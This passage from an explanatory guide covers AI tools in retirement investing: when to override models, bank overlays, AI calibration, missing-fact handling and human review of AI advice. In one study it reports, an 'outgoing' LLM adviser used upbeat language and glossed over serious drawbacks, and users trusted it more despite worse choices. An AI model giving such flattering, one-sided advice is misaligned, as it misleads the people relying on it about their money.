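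Many people ignore advice, or follow it until the first crash and then sell. A human adviser who talks a frightened client out of selling might help more than one who picks a slightly better allocation, and none of these tests would detect that. A chatbot available at any hour might also talk the client out of selling, or it might agree too readily that the client should sell. To find out, researchers would have to give some households access to an AI adviser and others not, then follow both groups through at least one bad market.

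### A test the couple can run

The couple can check how a particular tool responds to their circumstances. Bakshi and colleagues suggest that firms test their AI advisers by changing only the risk answer. The researchers' main audit and its checks took 47,264 requests and cost about 98 dollars, but a household can do a small version for free. The couple write one full description of their finances and ask what percentage to hold in shares. Then they change one thing at a time, starting a new conversation each time with the tool's memory switched off.

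The last three rows of the table below use the limits on shares from their capacity calculation, with a 4.5% withdrawal rate and a 50% fall in share prices.

| What they change | What the recommendation should do |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Stay within a few percentage points |
| Their risk answer, one level higher | Rise a little at most, and stay below their 40% limit |
| Add a pension of $12,000 a year from age 67, adjusted for inflation | Have room to rise, because the limit goes from 40% to 79% |
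| Add that they must repay the $100,000 loan they guaranteed for their daughter | Fall to 20% or less, because the limit halves |

They should repeat each version three or four times and compare the averages, since a single reply may be several points off by chance. If the risk answer moves the figure by 25 points while the pension and the loan hardly move it, the figure reflects how they feel about risk and not what they can afford. That figure is no basis for the decision, even if it is below 40%.

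## Overriding a model

Suppose the couple settle on 40% in shares, the limit from their capacity calculation, and have an AI tool repeat the calculation every year. Sooner or later they will want to hold a different percentage from the one it recommends. This would be an override, a human decision to depart from a model's recommendation in a particular case. A lender makes an override by approving an applicant the model rejected. An overlay is a documented adjustment that an institution adds to a model's output for a risk the model misses. For example, a bank might raise its estimated losses on every loan to exporters because its model has no data on a new tariff.

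### Three reasons people depart from a model

| Reason | In the couple's case | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a fact | One of them has a diagnosis that no record shows yet | Add the fact and run the model again, and override only if the model has no place for it |
| The world has left the conditions the model assumes | Shares and bonds start falling together, but the simulation treats them as unrelated | Stop relying on the affected results and rebuild the model |
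| The person dislikes the answer | Shares have fallen by 25% and they can't bear to watch | Keep to the plan for now, and reconsider their risk tolerance when markets are calmer |

People who dislike a model's answer are more likely to say that the world has changed than to admit their dislike, and they may believe what they say. If the couple want to sell because "this time is different", they can ask whether they would buy more shares on equally weak evidence.

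When the model lacks a fact, they can often enter it as a number instead of overriding the model. For example, if the diagnosis will add 6,000 dollars a year to their essential spending, then at a 4.5% withdrawal rate their floor rises from 800,000 dollars to about 933,000, and their limit on shares falls from 40% to 13%. They need overrides only for facts that they can't yet turn into a number, such as a medical scan result due in three months.

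### The broken leg

Paul Meehl, who compared expert with mechanical prediction, gave the standard example of a justified override. A statistical model predicts whether a person will go to the cinema, but someone then learns that the person has just broken a leg. The forecast should change, however good the model's record is. Feddersen (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, points out that the fact must be missing from the model, because otherwise the correction counts it twice. A broken leg is also so rare that the model has no data on it, and it is almost enough by itself to determine whether the person will go.

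People far too often think they have found a "broken leg", a fact decisive enough to justify overriding the model, partly because every case has something unusual about it. Suppose one loan application in a hundred contains such a fact, and a lender overrides the model on twenty of the hundred. At least nineteen of those overrides rest on details whose importance the lender had to guess. According to Feddersen's review of laboratory studies, people also find patterns in random fluctuations, and hindsight makes past surprises look predictable. In one experiment, participants kept adjusting forecasts because of rumours that were right only 62.5% of the time and gave no idea of the size of the change.

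Explaining the model helps a little. Feddersen gave people three versions of a program that forecast Walmart's sales. They made fewer harmful changes when they could see the parts of each forecast, such as the trend and the weekly cycle. They made the worst changes when they could alter those parts themselves, and they were most satisfied with the version that explained nothing. So the couple should ask their tool to explain its figure, but be wary of adjusting one assumption after another until they like the result.

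### How overrides turn out

Companies that forecast sales have good evidence on overrides, because they make thousands of forecasts and soon find out which were right. At the companies in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, managers changed 75% of the statistical forecasts on average, and 91% at one food manufacturer. Managers can't have had decisive facts that the model lacked in so many cases.

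*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Forecasters' adjustments typically improved accuracy for only slightly more than half of the products. Downward adjustments usually helped, especially large ones, while upward adjustments were more likely to do harm. There was only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of information the software lacked. An earlier study of more than 60,000 forecasts, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, found that small adjustments often reduced accuracy and larger ones tended to improve it, perhaps because people make large changes when they know something specific and small ones when they are just uneasy.

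People also differ in how well they override a model. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial and can override an algorithm's recommendation. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10%, who could be identified only by tracking their results, beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

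The closest evidence to a financial adviser's work comes from a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. Its AI model recommends whether to approve each loan, and on what terms. A loan officer then interviews the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision. Chen, Cheng and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024 (*The Value of Man in AI + Man*, 2026). The loans earned an average profit of 13,153 yuan each, about 9% more than the estimated 12,109 yuan under the AI's terms. But the officers' changes reduced the profit on about 43% of the loans.

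The officers did better when their notes recorded information unavailable to the model, such as support from the borrower's family or the background to a lawsuit. They did worse when the borrower came from their home town, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and during the busiest hours. They also did worse when they asked for figures that the AI had already processed, which fits Feddersen's warning about counting a fact twice.

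This result favours human judgement less than it seems to. The officers approved 27% more credit per loan than the AI recommended, and Chen and colleagues attribute most of the difference in profit to loan size. The estimate also assumes that borrowers would have been just as likely to default on the AI's terms. Very few borrowers in the sample failed to repay their loans, so the study can't show how loans on the officers' more generous terms would perform in a recession.

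Findings from other lending studies are mixed on how much human judgement adds. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which suppliers with more freedom to override an automated system's advice on customer credit reduced their risk further. They also cite a study of car loans in which machines outperformed human underwriters. Local knowledge seems to help with borrowers who look bad on paper. UCLA Anderson Review reports that as many as 15% of applicants refinancing subprime mortgages look too risky on the numbers alone but deserve approval, and that local underwriters avoid about half of these mistaken rejections.

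People may also do better than a model when conditions change suddenly. In *When Models Fail*, Khoei (2025) compared car loans approved automatically with those approved by credit analysts at the US finance arms of Nissan and Volkswagen. The chance of automatic approval jumps at certain credit scores, which allowed a comparison of otherwise similar borrowers just above and just below those scores. Before the pandemic, the two kinds of loan performed equally well. Among loans made after it began, those approved automatically were 3.6 percentage points more likely to default within one year, 9.1 points within two and 14.3 points within three. Khoei found that the analysts had responded to the pandemic by making smaller and shorter loans.

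The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. Only 2.7% of loans in the sample defaulted within three years, and crossing one of the thresholds raised the chance of automatic approval by about eight percentage points, so the method multiplies a small difference in defaults more than tenfold. The analysts were also deciding cases that the system had passed to them, which isn't quite the same as overriding it. Khoei found that lenders in general moved only a modest share of loans to human review during the pandemic, because they had too few analysts and couldn't quickly hire more.

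### Overlays at banks

The accounting standard IFRS 9 requires banks in Europe and many other places to set aside money for expected loan losses. Banks estimate these losses with models built on past defaults. The pandemic had no precedent in those data, so banks added overlays, which are adjustments to a model's estimates based on human judgement. Banks have since used overlays for energy shortages, inflation, war and climate change.

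The ECB's *IFRS 9 overlays and model improvements for novel risks* (2024) reviewed this practice at about fifty large banks. Overlays made up roughly a quarter of the money set aside against performing loans (those that borrowers were still repaying). That share showed no downward trend, although many people had expected it to shrink as new data arrived. Forvis Mazars' *Financial reporting of European banks* (2026) gives a lower figure, which fell from 12% at the end of 2023 to 9% at the end of 2025. That figure has a different base, so the two reports don't necessarily conflict.

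The ECB's most serious criticism is that the evidence suggests some banks used overlays to smooth their earnings, putting more away in good years. Banks with higher profits before these provisions set more aside through overlays, whereas the amounts from the models alone showed no such link. The ECB also found that some banks relied too heavily on purely subjective estimates. According to *European regulators turn up the heat on IFRS 9 model overlays*, the European Banking Authority and the Bank of England also raised concerns within a few weeks in late 2023.

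The ECB still prefers a well-founded overlay to forcing a new risk into a model without enough data, which makes the model worse, or ignoring the risk, which understates losses. It particularly criticises banks that rely on their old models' growth forecasts to capture every risk. A trade war might bankrupt exporters without changing total economic growth, and a bank can see this only if it looks at those borrowers separately. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) also lists overlays among the possible responses when a model stops performing as expected.

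### A model trusted too long and a limit set aside

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy and guarantee American mortgages. From 2002, their regulator used a stress test to decide how much capital they needed. Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen, economists at the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Boston, examined the test in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015). It understated losses because the regulator never updated its model of mortgage defaults while the test was in use, even as lending standards changed, and because its scenario for falling house prices was too mild. The two companies still met their capital requirements in early 2008, but the government took control of them that September and eventually put in about 190 billion dollars.

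JPMorgan made the opposite mistake in 2012. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, had built up a large position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers default. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, traces what happened. In January 2012, the office's value at risk exceeded its limit. The bank raised the limit temporarily, then hurriedly adopted a new model that the office itself had developed. The new model cut the office's measured value at risk overnight from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach. During the first quarter, the position grew from $51 billion to $157 billion, measured by the net amount of debt the contracts covered.

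The bank's own investigation found a spreadsheet error in the new model. To measure how much a rate had changed, the spreadsheet divided the change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the right answer is about 9.5%, but the spreadsheet would have given 4.8%. Checking one calculation by hand would have caught the error. In the first four months of the year, the office breached its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times. Another measure suggested that the position could lose 6.3 billion dollars in a year. A senior risk manager wrote that the numbers looked like "garbage", but the bank eventually lost at least 6.2 billion dollars.

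### Selling after a fall

Households are most tempted to override a model by selling shares after a crash. *Mind the Gap*, a 2025 study by the research firm Morningstar, estimated that the average dollar in US funds earned 7.0% a year over the ten years to the end of 2024, while the funds returned 8.2%. On 100,000 dollars, that is a difference of about 23,000 dollars over the decade. The gap depends on when investors moved money in and out, but bad judgement doesn't explain all of it. Someone who saves from every pay cheque also misses the returns earned before the money arrived, and the couple's monthly withdrawals could create a gap without any mistake.

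*When Do Investors Freak Out?* (Elkind, Kaminski and colleagues, 2022) examined about 650,000 US brokerage accounts for panic selling, in which a household sells nearly all its shares within a month. Such sales were rare but became more common in sharp downturns, and investors over 45 were more prone to them. About 31% of the sellers never bought risky investments again during the study.

The couple's plan already allows for a fall in prices, so a fall is not a missing fact. Suppose shares fall by 25% just after they retire with 40% in shares. Their shares drop from 400,000 dollars to 300,000, which leaves them with 900,000 including their 600,000 in bonds. They had planned to survive a fall of 50%. To reach that, shares would have to lose another third of their value, or 100,000 dollars, which would leave the couple at their floor of 800,000. The plan is working, so the fall by itself is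 no reason to sell. But they also can't buy more shares without risking the floor. If they went back up to 40% in shares and the total fall then reached 50%, they would end up 20,000 dollars below it.

A tool that simply reruns the formula, with 900,000 dollars and another 50% fall to survive, will limit shares to 22%, below the 33% the couple hold. But another 50% fall would bring the total fall to 62.5%, a stricter test than the one they chose. They can adopt the stricter test if they think it is right, but then they should explain why they didn't choose it before the crash.

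Selling is right when the couple's capacity for loss has fallen. Suppose the bank also makes them repay the 100,000-dollar loan they guaranteed for their daughter. They would then have 800,000 dollars, which is their floor, and couldn't afford to lose any of it. They would need to sell their shares, spend less or find more income, whatever they expect prices to do. The usual advice never to sell in a crash assumes investors can wait for a recovery, which they could no longer do.

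### How sure they need to be

If their capacity hasn't changed, selling is a bet on prices. Let p be the chance that an override is right, G the gain if it is right and L the loss if it is wrong, both compared with following the model. The expected gain is p × G − (1 − p) × L, which is positive when:

> p > L ÷ (G + L)

Suppose the couple sell their 300,000 dollars of shares. If prices fall another 20% and the couple then buy back, they save 60,000 dollars. If prices rise 30% first and the couple give up and buy back, they miss out on 90,000 dollars. They should sell only if they are more than 60% sure that the fall will come first (90,000 ÷ 150,000). Taxes and trading costs of 6,000 dollars would raise this to 64%.

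Being right 60% of the time takes no skill here. If a price moves in small random steps with no tendency to rise or fall, it will drop 20% before it rises 30% in 60% of cases. A couple who sold on a coin toss would be right that often and gain nothing on average. Because shares have tended to rise over time, the real figure is probably lower. To profit, the couple would have to know something that other investors don't.

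The rule treats every dollar as equally valuable, which is wrong for people close to their floor. If another loss would put food and heating at risk, they might reasonably count the 60,000 dollars double. The threshold then falls to 90,000 ÷ 210,000, or 43%, and selling can make sense even if a recovery is more likely than not.

### Why experience won't settle it

The couple might hope to find out over time whether they are good at overrides. Suppose gains and losses are the same size, so the break-even point is 50%, and their true success rate is 60%. They want a test that a pure guesser would pass only 5% of the time, and that they would pass 80% of the time. The number of overrides they need is:

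> n = ((1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5))² ≈ 153

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on a bell curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. At two overrides a year, the couple would need more than 76 years. If their true success rate were 55%, they would need 617 overrides. A shorter record is easy to misread, since a guesser has a 17% chance of getting at least seven out of ten right. Several sales in the same crash don't count as separate tests, because one recovery would prove them all wrong.

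An institution can learn much faster. The loan officers in Chen and colleagues' study handled about 770 loans each, enough for the company to compare them. It would also need to count the amounts gained and lost, because a few large losses can outweigh many small successes. Scoring people can have side effects. When the company began explicitly judging its officers on the quality of their loans as well as the number, conflicts of interest did less damage, but tiredness and distrust of the AI did more.

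### A procedure for overrides

1. **Write down the acceptable grounds in advance.** The couple might list a diagnosis, a demand to repay the guaranteed loan and the loss of a pension. A fall in share prices should not be on the list. EU guidance on banks' credit ratings, which the Open Risk Manual's *Human Judgement* quotes, similarly asks banks to list permitted justifications beforehand wherever possible.
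2. **Name the missing fact.** They should be able to state it in one sentence and show that the model doesn't already include it. An AI tool can search the model's inputs for it. They shouldn't ask the tool for reasons to sell, because it will probably find some.
3. **Limit the size.** The couple might allow themselves to move no more than ten percentage points at a time, unless they are about to fall below their floor. The EU guidance limits overrides that lower a borrower's estimated risk but not those that raise it. The break-even rule explains why. If a loan earns 10 when the borrower repays and loses 60 on a default, a lender should be 86% sure before approving an applicant the model rejected, but only 14% sure before rejecting one it approved.
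4. **Set an expiry date.** On that date, the couple return to the model's figure unless they write down a new reason. Otherwise a temporary sale can become permanent, as it did for many of the panic sellers.
5. **Log it and score it.** *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024) recommends recording each change to a forecast and later comparing both versions with what happened. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for forecasting drug sales, scores an adjustment by subtracting the error after it from the error before it, so a positive score means that the adjustment helped.

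An entry for the medical scan might look like this.

| Item | What the couple write |
|---|---|
| Model's figure on 1 March | 40% in shares |
| Override | 30% in shares |
| Missing fact | A scan result, due in May, that could mean paying for care |
| Why the model can't use it yet | They don't know what the care would cost |
| Expiry | 1 June, when they enter the cost or go back to 40% |
| Score | What their savings would be worth on 1 June at 30% and at 40%, and whether they needed the care |

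If shares rise by 5% before June, the override will have cost the couple about 5,000 dollars on the 100,000 they moved, less whatever that money earned elsewhere. This wouldn't make it a mistake, because they gave up the gain to protect themselves against a bill they might have had to pay. They should score the financial result separately from their reason for the override. Even ten entries will be too few to show whether they can beat the model, but enough to show how often the fact it was missing mattered and whether they went back to the plan on time.

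## Recognising the limits of competence

An override works only if someone notices that the model is missing a fact. The tool may give a fluent answer without that fact. An adviser may not know the subject well, or may earn more from one answer than from another. The couple may be unable to tell whether the advice is good.

### How far to trust a tool's confidence

If asked, an AI tool will give its confidence in each answer as a percentage. The tool is calibrated if that percentage matches how often it is right. Suppose it gives 50 answers with 80% confidence. If 40 are right, it is calibrated at that level, and if only 30 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

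A calibrated tool can still be unhelpful. Suppose three tools each get 80 of 100 questions right.

| Tool | Stated confidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on every answer | 0.16 |
| B | 95% on 80 answers (76 right) and 20% on the other 20 (4 right) | 0.07 |
| C | 98% on every answer | 0.19 |

The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Tools A and B are both calibrated, but only B's percentages show the couple which 20 answers to check first. Tool C is just as accurate, but its score is slightly worse than the 0.1875 expected from someone who guesses among four options and gives each guess a 25% chance of being right.

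In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, and five did worse than a guesser. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored best at 0.103 (lower is better), almost the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than older Google models, so newer models do not necessarily score better. None of the four question types covered finance.

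Evidence from finance is thinner. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked six models 41 questions about invented finance and insurance documents. Given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 98% confidence but was right 83% of the time. When Claude Fable 5 was at least 90% confident, it averaged 94% confidence and was right 95% of the time. Adding irrelevant documents made it mildly overconfident. The automatic grader rejected some correct answers, for example because a date was in a different format, so GPT-5.6 Sol's real gap is probably smaller than 15 points.

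A model's confidence is least useful when it is predicting share prices. In the trading test by Zhu and colleagues, ten models' confidence in their trades differed from their results by an average of 25 to 43 percentage points, depending on the model. Anyone who is right about half the time but claims to be 80% sure has a gap of 30 points, so gaps of this size are unsurprising.

The couple can test their own tool on questions they can check, such as fund prices and drawdowns. A calibrated tool that gives 30 answers with 90% confidence has only about a 3% chance of getting 23 or fewer right. If theirs does that badly, they should ignore its percentages and check every answer that matters. A good result would apply only to similar questions, and wouldn't show that the tool can judge how much loss they can bear.

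### Guessing, declining or asking

A tool that lacks a fact can guess, decline to answer or ask for it. Older models mostly guessed. When *EconCausal* (2025) withheld the context needed to answer finance questions, GPT-4o answered "unknown" only 9% of the time.

Some newer models decline to answer far more often, but not necessarily because they have detected that something is missing. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, first with the right answer on the list and then without it. ChatGPT Astra declined 63% of the questions even when the right answer was listed, while GPT-5.6 Sol declined almost none. Removing the right answer raised the rate of declining by only five percentage points on average.

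A model can also decline to answer without identifying what is missing. In *RealFin*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed a necessary fact from finance exam questions and made "none of the above" the correct choice. On the English questions, GPT-OSS-120B chose it 89% of the time but identified the missing fact in only 21% of cases, with an average confidence of 96%. A refusal like that wouldn't help the couple, who need to know what information to supply.

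AI models find it even harder to ask users what they mean. Meta's operating income for 2023 was $46.75 billion for the whole company and $62.87 billion for its main group of apps, so a question about "Meta's operating income" has two defensible answers. *FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) collected 173 questions of this kind. The five models tested in full each got at least 90% right when told which meaning the user intended. When the models had to find out by asking yes-or-no questions, the best of the five got 29% right, and the best in a smaller trial of other models got 44%. These scores understate how well models do on ordinary questions, because the dataset excludes questions whose intended meaning a model could easily guess.

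The couple are more likely to meet this problem when they sell something. In *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026) had AI agents calculate what an investor in India would receive from selling a fund. The answer depended partly on where the investor lived, because India withholds tax on such gains from non-residents. When the investor's record didn't include residency, Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the investor as living in India in all 20 runs, and none of its answers mentioned this assumption. For a non-resident, that would overstate a payment of about 536,000 rupees by 16,500.

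Yadav and colleagues chose Gemini 3.1 Pro because it had failed in earlier trials, so their study shows how such errors happen but not how common they are. When the newer GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash could look up the fact, they did so unprompted and gave the right figure in all 20 runs.

Telling a model to check for missing facts can reduce wrong answers, but it can also lead to unnecessary questions. When Yadav and colleagues had a small model compare its data with the question before answering, its wrong answers fell from 38 to 9 out of 53. Its plainly correct answers also fell, from 11 to none, because it kept asking questions. Even with complete data, it asked questions in 21 of 53 cases. That would be a nuisance when the couple wants to know a fund's past return, but they should accept a few unnecessary questions before a large sale.

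### Whether people can tell good advice from bad

The couple might hope to notice when a tool's advice is poor. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025), presented at the information retrieval conference SIGIR, tested whether people can. The researchers recruited 64 people through a university and analysed the results of 60.

Each participant played an investor described in a short text, such as a cautious investor who wanted regular dividends. An LLM adviser asked about the investor's preferences, then discussed four companies one at a time. The participant then ranked the companies, and the researchers calculated the correlation between that ranking and one based on an expert's scores. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings match, and 0 means they are unrelated.

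One group of 29 tried two advisers, one that knew nothing about the investor and one that used the preferences it had collected. A second group of 31 tried two advisers that both used the preferences, one outgoing and cheerful and the other careful and reserved.

| Adviser | Correlation with the expert's ranking | Willingness to use it, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Knew nothing about the investor | 0.11 | 5.3 |
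| Used the investor's preferences | 0.31 | 5.5 |
| Used them, outgoing manner | 0.12 | 5.5 |
| Used them, careful manner | 0.26 | 4.9 |

In the first group, using the preferences helped only if the adviser had got them right. The correlation was then 0.48, but it fell to −0.23 when the adviser had got most of them wrong, which means participants tended to prefer unsuitable shares. Participants hardly noticed the difference between the two advisers. They trusted both about equally, and their ratings differed significantly on only one of seven questions, about whether the adviser provided the knowledge they needed.

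The second group was significantly more willing to use the outgoing adviser, although the rankings made by that adviser's users were further from the expert's. Participants whose preferences both advisers had understood also trusted the outgoing one more (5.2 against 4.7). The outgoing adviser used more positive language and tended to pass over serious drawbacks, while the careful one gave a more balanced account.

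These results have several weaknesses. All the advisers ran on Llama 3.1 8B, which was already a small model when the researchers tested it in October and November 2024, and today's leading models are far better. The participants were role-playing and had no money at stake. Takayanagi and colleagues report no significance test for the gap between 0.12 and 0.26, and a group of 29 may be too small to reveal a modest difference in trust. Still, better models won't by themselves help people spot the bad advice that remains, and subtler errors may be harder to notice.

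The couple have probably reached the limit of their competence if they can't explain a recommendation to each other without rereading it, or if they accept it mainly because the adviser seemed confident or kind. They can ask the tool to restate the advice as a plain list of reasons, costs and drawbacks, which removes most of the persuasive tone. If they still can't name anything that would make the advice wrong, they should wait and ask someone who can.

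### Where a human adviser's competence ends

A human adviser may well understand the couple better than a tool. In the same study, a financial expert identified 85% of the investors' preferences, compared with 70% for the LLM. The gap was widest for a risk-taking investor, where the expert identified 89% and the LLM 53%. But the expert held only nine interviews, and understanding a client doesn't guarantee good advice.

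For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), the economists Sendhil Mullainathan, Markus Noeth and Antoinette Schoar sent trained actors with different portfolios to advisers in the Boston area. The advisers often encouraged clients to chase recent high returns. They also pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even when the client already had a cheap, well-diversified portfolio.

Advisers may recommend expensive funds because they earn more from them, but some sincerely believe in the funds. In *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (2021), Juhani Linnainmaa, Brian Melzer and Alessandro Previtero found that Canadian advisers investing their own money traded often, chased returns and bought expensive funds, much as their clients did, and continued after leaving the industry. Disclosing a commission wouldn't correct that kind of mistake. If advisers can be wrong about funds,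 their own subject, the couple should be even more careful when they ask one about tax law or bankruptcy.

Investors can easily miss the cost of a commission. In India, they can buy the same fund portfolio directly or through a distributor, whose commission comes out of the fund. Yadav and colleagues calculate that one large fund returned 14.72% a year over three years to direct buyers and 13.97% to those who used a distributor. On an investment of a million rupees, the difference over the three years was about 29,300 rupees.

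Advisers who take no commission can have conflicts of interest too. Suppose the couple's adviser charges 1% a year of the money under management. If they spend 300,000 dollars of it on an annuity, which pays a guaranteed income for life, the adviser loses 3,000 dollars a year in fees. The adviser may have good reasons to recommend against the annuity, but the couple should know about the lost fees when they hear those reasons.

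Specialists' competence also has limits. In 2017, members of the British Steel pension scheme had to decide what to do with their pensions, and nearly 8,000 gave up a guaranteed income to transfer their money elsewhere. The FCA later found that nearly half of the advice it reviewed was unsuitable, although firms needed its permission to advise on such transfers. Many advisers were paid only if the client transferred, an arrangement the FCA banned in most cases in 2020.

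An adviser who answers every question immediately and never suggests consulting anyone else may be working outside their competence. The couple can ask how many similar cases the adviser has handled in the past year, and should ask for a referral if there were none. They can also ask what the adviser would earn if the couple did nothing. If the answer is nothing, they should pay someone else a fixed fee for a second opinion.

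### When to see a specialist

In these six situations, the couple shouldn't rely on an AI tool or a general adviser alone.

| Situation | Why it needs a specialist |
|---|---|
| Borrowing to invest | Debt magnifies losses, and the lender may force a sale at the worst time. If the couple borrowed 500,000 dollars to add to their million, a one-third fall would wipe out half of their own money. |
| Options (contracts to buy or sell at a set price) | Some can lose far more than the investor received for them. Someone who sells the right to buy shares they don't own has no upper limit on the loss. |
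| Giving up a guaranteed pension | They usually can't reverse it, and they take on the risk of poor returns and of living longer than expected. |
| Cross-border tax | Two countries may tax the same money. The bill depends on residence, citizenship and treaties, and a tool may assume the usual case. |
| A large holding of an employer's shares | Their wages and savings could disappear together. Tax rules and limits on trading by staff can also affect when they should sell. |
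| Insolvency | The order in which they pay creditors can matter legally, and a court may reverse a payment to a relative. Cashing in a pension to pay debts may use up money that creditors couldn't have touched. |

The couple should see someone who specialises in that problem, such as a tax adviser who knows both countries' rules or a lawyer who handles bankruptcies. An AI tool can still help them prepare by gathering documents, explaining terms and drafting questions, which may shorten a meeting they pay for by the hour.

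### A test before acting

Suppose the couple decide to cut shares from 70% to 40% of their portfolio, and a tool recommends selling $300,000 of shares and buying bonds. The arithmetic is right, but the couple never mentioned that they have two accounts, and the tool didn't prompt them for this information.

Half of their shares, worth 350,000 dollars, are in a taxable account, and the other half are in a retirement account with all their bonds. The shares in the taxable account cost them 40% of what they are worth now, so selling 300,000 dollars' worth would produce a gain of 180,000 dollars. At an illustrative tax rate of 15%, they would owe 27,000 dollars, enough to pay for nine months of essentials. Their savings would fall to 973,000 dollars, which would lower their limit on shares from 40% to 36%. In the United States, they could make the same switch inside the retirement account and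 owe nothing at the time.

Before they act on any recommendation, the couple can write down three things and then ask again.

| Step | What the couple write |
|---|---|
| The decision | Sell 300,000 dollars of shares and buy bonds |
| What would make it wrong | A tax bill that a different sale would avoid |
| Facts the tool never had | Which account holds which shares, what they paid for them, and their income this year and next |
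| The answer with those facts | Make the switch inside the retirement account |

Users can find missing facts they haven't thought of by asking the tool which facts would change its recommendation. They should ask this before supplying any facts. Asking a second AI tool whether the first answer looks right is a weaker check. When Yadav and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol judge other models' answers, it passed 42 of the 52 answers that had picked one meaning of a vague question without saying so.

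The couple should then supply the facts in a new conversation and require the tool to use them. In one of Yadav and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 3.1 Pro looked up the investor's details in only one of ten runs when a tool description only mentioned them, but in all ten when the instructions required it to. Even that may not be enough, since in another version the model looked up the investor's residency in all 15 runs and still gave the figure for a resident in 14.

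If the recommendation changes, as it does here, the first answer didn't fit the couple's accounts, and they should check the new facts against their statements before selling anything. If it stays the same, they should ask the tool to show where each fact enters the calculation, because it may not have used them. Small changes in a suggested percentage mean little, since a tool can give different answers to the same question.

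Sometimes an investor can't supply a fact that the decision to sell depends on. They may have lost the record of what they paid for the shares, or not know whether a move abroad would change the tax. They should postpone the sale until someone can find out, unless waiting would put their essential spending at risk.

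## Reviewing the tool's work and answering for the decision

Human review often improves a tool's work, but a reviewer can also make good work worse. Most of the checks described so far are based on the assumption that review helps. Someone also has to answer for the result, and people may trust a recommendation more because a human approved it, even if the human added nothing.

### Whether a reviewer improves the result

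*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, most of them on AI older than today's chatbots. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same group's automated update, draws on many more results. Both measure differences in units of standard deviation.

| Comparison | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
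| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.53 means the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. But a person and AI together still do worse, on average, than whichever of them is better alone. The margin of error on the new figure for that loss runs from 0.18 to 0.52, so the loss hasn't clearly grown since 2024. Results also differ so much between studies that the average is a poor guide to any single task. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found losses in making decisions and gains in creating content.

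Much depends on who is better at the task. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the 2024 analysis found that the combination beat the better of the two by 0.46 when people were more accurate than the AI, and fell short by 0.54 when the AI was more accurate. Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen:

> accuracy after review = a + (1 − a) × c − a × f

Here a is the tool's accuracy, c is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f is the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils. If c is 40% and f is 3%, review raises the accuracy of a tool that is right 70% of the time to about 80%. The same review lowers the accuracy of a tool that is right 95% of the time to about 94%, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. This reviewer helps only when the tool's accuracy is below about 93%.

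A reviewer can do less damage by sending a doubtful answer back for recalculation than by replacing it. The formula also counts every error equally, though some errors matter far more to the couple than others. Noticing that the tool left out the loan they guaranteed for their daughter would outweigh introducing a few errors into the fund figures.

### What a human signature adds

In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large German savings bank in 2021 to test whether bankers improve an AI's advice and whether customers follow that advice more when a banker is involved. Their model, which was not an LLM, was trained on about a million past loans to predict which borrowers would default, and it was right 73% of the time.

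Twenty-seven bankers each judged ten loans as possible investments, first alone and then after seeing the model's risk rating. Their final recommendations differed from the model's in 30% of cases and were about three percentage points less accurate, a difference small enough to be chance.

The researchers then gave 130 customers 100 euros to invest or keep for each of ten loans. A lottery decided which customers would receive the real outcome of one of their choices. Customers chose, saw advice and chose again. One group learned that the advice came from an AI and another that it came from a banker working with an AI. A third group saw the same advice as the second but heard only about the banker.

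On the four loans where the model and the bankers gave the same advice, customers followed it 79% of the time when they knew a banker had worked with the AI, and 68% of the time when they thought it came from the AI alone. Across all ten loans, the gap was about 16 points after adjusting for other differences. It was 21 points for riskier loans, but for safer loans it was too small to distinguish from chance. Customers who didn't know about the AI followed the advice about as often as those who did.

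An online follow-up experiment, with 87 people in the analysis, suggested that a banker's involvement leads people to follow advice mainly by making them feel more comfortable with it. The researchers found no evidence that people followed the advice because they thought it more accurate.

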